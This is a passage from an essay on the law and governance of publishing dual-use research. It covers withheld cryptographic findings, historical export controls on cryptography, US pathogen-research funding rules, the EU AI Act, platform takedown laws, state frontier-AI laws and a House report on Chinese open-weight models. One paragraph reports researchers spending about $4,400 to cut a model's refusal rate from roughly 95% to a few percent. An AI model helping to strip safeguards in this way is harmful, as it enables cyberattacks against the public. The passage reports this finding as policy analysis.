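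The finder could take on more of this work. Project Zero often suggests a fix along with its report, and an AI company could send a tested fix with every flaw. It could also report the most dangerous flaws first and hold the others back until the maintainers have caught up, though attackers might find those in the meantime. Paying maintainers would help as well. PHP's developers could put their other work aside in August because the Foundation employed several of them full time. Conferences could ask researchers who report hundreds of AI-found flaws in a paper to show that they sent fixes too.

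### Cryptographic weaknesses with the evidence withheld

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public. They advise moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards based on different mathematics, and both plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

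An encryption algorithm has no vendor that can fix it for everyone, so the companies had to choose whom to tell. They also set no date for publishing the details. Without a deadline, outsiders have no way to press the companies or the government to act.

The case for withholding the methods is strong because replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and nobody could withdraw an attack once it was published. Defenders can also switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works, whereas veterinary laboratories needed to know the withheld H5N1 mutations to look for them in birds.

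They do, however, need to know what to replace first, because a hospital with dozens of old systems can't change them all in a month. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies didn't reveal whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Official advice was also confusing. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint notice with two other agencies that day, it found no immediate and widespread threat.

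Government experts can check the findings. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The weaknesses are real, but outsiders can't judge how serious they are or whether the official timetable is fast enough. The intelligence agencies and companies that can judge also have other interests. The agencies read foreign communications as well as protecting their own, and the companies benefit when the public hears how capable their unreleased models are.

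Anthropic had published its previous cryptographic findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to verify. A computer-checked proof would help, but an expert would still have to confirm that the theorem described the attack correctly.

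A company could sometimes demonstrate a secret attack without explaining it. An outside cryptographer would create a new key, and the company would break it and return the answer. This only works if the attack is fast enough to carry out, and many important results make an attack faster but still far too slow to run. For these, independent cryptographers could read the full proof under a confidentiality agreement, much as IBBIS vets researchers who want the protein data.

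The companies could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their reports, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The code wouldn't reveal the contents, but when the reports came out, readers could use it to confirm that the text hadn't changed since December 2026. This would be more useful if the companies also set a publication date, even one several years away. A conference would normally insist on seeing the evidence before announcing a result like this, but the companies announced it on their own websites, where no reviewer could ask for it.

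## Laws and funding conditions behind the venues

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government before announcing their cryptographic findings in December 2026. Academic cryptographers in the 1970s were much less willing to let the government influence what they published, and officials had few legal means to compel them. The dispute between these researchers and the government was an early test of whether law could make computing researchers follow a publication norm.

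### The 1977 letter to IEEE

On 7 July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the engineering publisher IEEE by letter that authors who published or presented work on cryptography might be breaking export law. US rules treated encryption as a weapon and covered technical information as well as equipment. Foreigners read IEEE's journals and attended its meetings, so a paper could count as an export. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, but journalists soon discovered that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA).

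IEEE didn't start screening papers. The export rules made whoever wanted to publish responsible for getting approval, so IEEE suggested that authors ask the State Department. This left individual researchers at risk of prosecution, though the government prosecuted nobody. At an IEEE symposium that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers himself, because a long court case would do less damage to a tenured professor than to a new graduate.

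The NSA then sought a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send the agency their manuscripts before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and an advisory committee could hear disputes, but authors and journals would make the final decision. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraint unnecessary.

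Under the compliance model, the NSA had little influence over a professor who ignored it, because it couldn't penalize them. It had more influence over companies that needed export licences. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, after the NSA objected. Copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and the activist John Gilmore obtained one and posted it online.

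### Limits on stopping publication in advance

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to impose a prior restraint, the legal term for stopping someone from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't overcome the "heavy presumption" against such restraints. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers applied similar reasoning to cryptography, advising the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they made scientists get permission to publish ideas developed without government involvement.

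In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order did not stop similar material from appearing elsewhere. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed such material.

Courts later extended some of this protection to software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights might get weaker protection, because people read source code to learn how a program works but seldom read weights for their ideas. In January 2025 the US government wrote export controls for the weights of the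 most advanced models, but it exempted published weights and abandoned the controls four months later.

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private venues, so NeurIPS can refuse a paper that no official could suppress. Officials might therefore ask a conference to refuse papers for them, but the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they can't coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. They may still try persuasion, which is hard to distinguish from a threat when they also regulate the venue or fund its authors. Other countries have more room to intervene. The Dutch government, for example, required an export licence for the H5N1 paper.

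### Conditions on research money

The US government can refuse to fund research even if it couldn't stop anyone from publishing it. In March 2012, soon after the H5N1 dispute began, it told federal agencies to look for dual-use research of concern among the projects they funded. A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to review such projects too. The government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS from 2014 to 2017, and then introduced a special review for work likely to produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen.

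A policy issued in 2024 merged and broadened these rules. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order suspending funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks or risks any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. It works as follows:

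1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets the definition and confirms this in writing.
2. An official at the researcher's institution certifies the application, under penalty of law.
3. If the project might produce one of the outcomes, the researcher and an institutional committee assess its risks and plan how to avoid them.
4. A single independent board advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
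5. If funded research unexpectedly meets the definition, the researcher must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

After a breach, both the researcher and the institution can lose their current funding and, for up to five years, their eligibility for federal life-science funding. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous.

If compliance again takes an invented 10 days, the break-even chance of a five-year penalty (about 1,825 days) is 10/1,825, or roughly one in 180, compared with one in six for the conference refusal in the first section. Even light auditing could therefore persuade a scientist who depends on federal grants to do the paperwork. It might not persuade one who would have to give up a favourite experiment, which is a far greater loss than 10 days.

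Refusing a grant also stops work earlier than refusing a publication. The researcher has no results yet that could leak, and changing the plan may mean rewriting only a few pages. A refused applicant can look for private money, but a high-security laboratory is expensive, and any institution that takes federal life-science funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year.

The policy suggests that journals "consider" special review procedures for potentially dangerous work, but places no firm duty on them. A journal can, however, trigger a federal obligation by telling authors to identify such research in their cover letters. Researchers covered by the policy must then describe their precautions and say whether the institutional committee reviewed the project.

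### The policy in late 2026

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, says that flagged projects will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy gave agencies until 17 November to issue guidance, but another gives them until mid-January 2027. Institutions also have until mid-January to set up their committees.

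Zhan says 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy has also replaced lists of agents with a broad judgement about risk. This could cover hazards that no list names, but applicants can't easily tell what officials will prohibit. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation worry about the vague wording. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps to detect and treat disease.

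These conditions mostly don't apply to AI research. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a listed foreign person or institution is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that an interagency group will monitor AI's use in biology instead. A science funder could still require grant holders to test a model for misuse before releasing its weights, but this would apply to a university laboratory and not to a company that trains its models with investors' money.

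### Publishing a model under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to both companies and universities. Its main duties fall on "providers", who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market or into service. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and to general-purpose models, such as large language models.

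The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position* that authors can lose this exemption by publishing a model. They point out that the exemption covers putting a model into service, for instance inside a laboratory, but doesn't mention placing it on the market. Under the Act, people can make a model available on the market free of charge, so uploading one to Hugging Face might count as placing it on the market.

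Suppose a university team studying bias builds a system that ranks job applicants. The team can use it internally under the research exemption. If it then posts a working demo, it could become the provider of a high-risk system under Wernick and Meding's reading. It would need risk management, detailed documentation and security measures, and would have to maintain them after the paper came out. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is at least €15 million. An open-source licence wouldn't remove these duties, because the Act's exemption for open-source AI excludes high-risk systems.

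The best counterargument is that the Act defines making a product available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". Under EU guidance, whether an activity is commercial depends on how regularly someone supplies products and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count. A doctoral student who uploads one model with a paper doesn't look much like a business. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights and covers public bodies, so courts should read "commercial" broadly. Their argument seems more persuasive for a hospital that keeps supplying a diagnostic tool than for the student.

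Many research models also fall outside the categories that carry heavy duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a model counts as general-purpose only if training it took more than 10²³ calculations, which is beyond the budget of most university groups. Wernick and Meding themselves think regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations first. Their more convincing argument is that the law is unclear and that university lawyers will respond by advising against release.

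The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-weight general-purpose models from some requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

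Conferences can add their own penalties to the Act's. According to Wernick and Meding, ICML's research ethics rules require authors to comply with the Act. If publishing a model does trigger the Act, ICML could reject a paper over a breach that no regulator had noticed. Authors would then face conflicting pressures, because major conferences also encourage them to release models and code. They could usually avoid the conflict by withholding the weights, but this would make their research less open.

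Wernick and Meding suggest that authors might reduce their legal risk by uploading weights without a demo, since the high-risk duties apply to systems rather than to models alone. A hub could help by letting authors turn demos off by default. Removing demos would be an odd way to reduce harm, though, because people with bad intentions could still use the weights, and demos mostly help everyone else.

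### What hosts must remove

The AI Act contains little about platforms that host other people's models. Gorwa and Veale argued that AI law does not fully cover model hubs, and neither does platform law, which lawmakers wrote with posts and videos in mind.

The EU's Digital Services Act is the main platform law that applies to these venues. A host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it doesn't act quickly after someone reports the material. It must provide a way to report illegal content and tell uploaders why their material was removed. Larger platforms must also hear appeals and take part in outside dispute settlement, which is why Hugging Face's users can take a dispute to a certified body. The Act doesn't let governments require hosts to monitor everything they store.

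These duties apply only if another law makes the content illegal. A model that gives good advice on cyberattacks might be dangerous but lawful to host, and then a report creates no duty to remove it. Legislators can change this for particular kinds of model. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it an offence to possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child abuse images. Under a law like that, the model file itself is illegal, even before anyone misuses it.

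The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms built around users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't. Because the law covers images and not the tools that make them, a person shown in a fake image on a model's page could demand that the image be removed, but probably not the model that produced it. Conferences are exempt from the removal duty because they select what they publish.

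While the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give uploaders reasons for a removal and a chance to appeal, the Take It Down Act has no appeal process. It also protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, so they have good reason to remove first and check later. Most people would accept some mistaken removals to get fake nudes taken down quickly, but the same arrangement would be hard to defend for research models.

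### State laws on frontier developers

Laws in California, New York and Illinois target the companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

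None of these laws requires conferences, preprint servers or hubs to check what other people upload. Hugging Face's new owner, Nvidia, could be covered as a developer if it trains a large enough model, but not for hosting other people's models on the site.

The laws apply even to developers who don't submit their work to conferences. OpenAI could publish the GPT-4 report without any conference's approval, but a large developer can't avoid a state law by skipping peer review. The laws also create public documents that a venue could ask for. Hugging Face could require a link to the developer's safety framework before listing a new frontier model, and a volunteer could check the link in a minute. This requirement would add little for companies that already face a fine, but it would matter more for foreign or smaller developers outside these laws if the hub applied it to everyone.

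### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, proposed restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced the results of an investigation that had begun in April. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE.

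The investigation's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading model repository over the previous year. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months, although it could move most other uses almost immediately. Anysphere had built its main model on one from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it.

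The report makes 12 recommendations. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include an American programme for open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover the government's own systems and allow narrow waivers.

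These restrictions would fall mainly on buyers and users, not hubs. Hugging Face could keep hosting Moonshot's models, but a company with federal contracts would have a reason not to use them in that work. This avoids having to prevent downloads, which is difficult. The approach resembles CAST's decision to stop counting NeurIPS papers, because it makes what a venue offers less valuable without restricting the venue itself.

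A bill of materials would still need reliable records, and hubs are an obvious place to keep them. The comparison software that could find copies of gated models could also check uploaders' claims about a model's origin. Federal contractors would then have a reason to prefer models with a verified history, which would reward developers for documenting their models well.

The report gives stronger evidence of dependence than of harm. In the parts that Bot Mutiny read, the chairs do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law, but they cite a test of Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which can build complete cyberattacks. For an estimated $4,400, researchers reduced the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is a reason to worry about any capable open model, wherever its developer is based. A ban based on nationality would burden companies that use harmless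 Chinese models, and it would not cover American models that are just as dangerous as Zhipu's.

As of October, the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models but relied on narrower measures such as procurement bans, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### What legal backing could cost

Laws can add penalties that venues can't impose. Suppose a regulator has a chance r of penalising a breach and the penalty costs the author F. Compliance is then worthwhile when

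c < p × L + r × F

In the first section's example, an author whose paper was already on arXiv faced an expected loss of 7.5 days if half of breaches led to a refusal, which was less than the 10 days of work needed to comply. If the regulator catches one breach in a hundred (r = 0.01) and F is equivalent to 1,000 days, both invented figures, the law adds 10 days to the expected loss, so the author complies.

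The same penalty can discourage harmless research when the law is unclear. Suppose an author would gain the equivalent of 5 days of work by releasing a safe model, but sees a 1 in 100 chance that a regulator will wrongly impose the penalty. The expected penalty is 10 days of work, so the author keeps the model private. The university may be even more cautious, because it would share the penalty but gain little from extra citations. Clear exemptions would help more than smaller fines. Wernick and Meding ask the EU to clarify when academic publication triggers the Act and which disclaimers limit an author's liability.

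Strict rules may also lead developers to withhold models from a region or host them elsewhere. Developers and hubs can block European users, and Meta's 2024 licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. If the United States made hubs liable for every hazardous upload, some developers would use a Chinese hub such as ModelScope, where American regulators would have less power and safety researchers might have less contact with staff. A duty on large developers is harder to escape because they want customers in California and New York wherever they host their files, but it does less to restrain an anonymous uploader with no customers.

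Liability would also give hubs a reason to remove too much. A hub could be fined for keeping a dangerous model, but deleting a useful one would only lose it a few downloads and annoy the developer. Informal pressure has the same effect with even less protection for users, as when payment companies forced Civitai to ban models of real people. Formal law can at least require published reasons and an independent appeal, and venues can check its text before they act. The sanctions dispute, in which NeurIPS linked to the wrong list, shows why that check matters.
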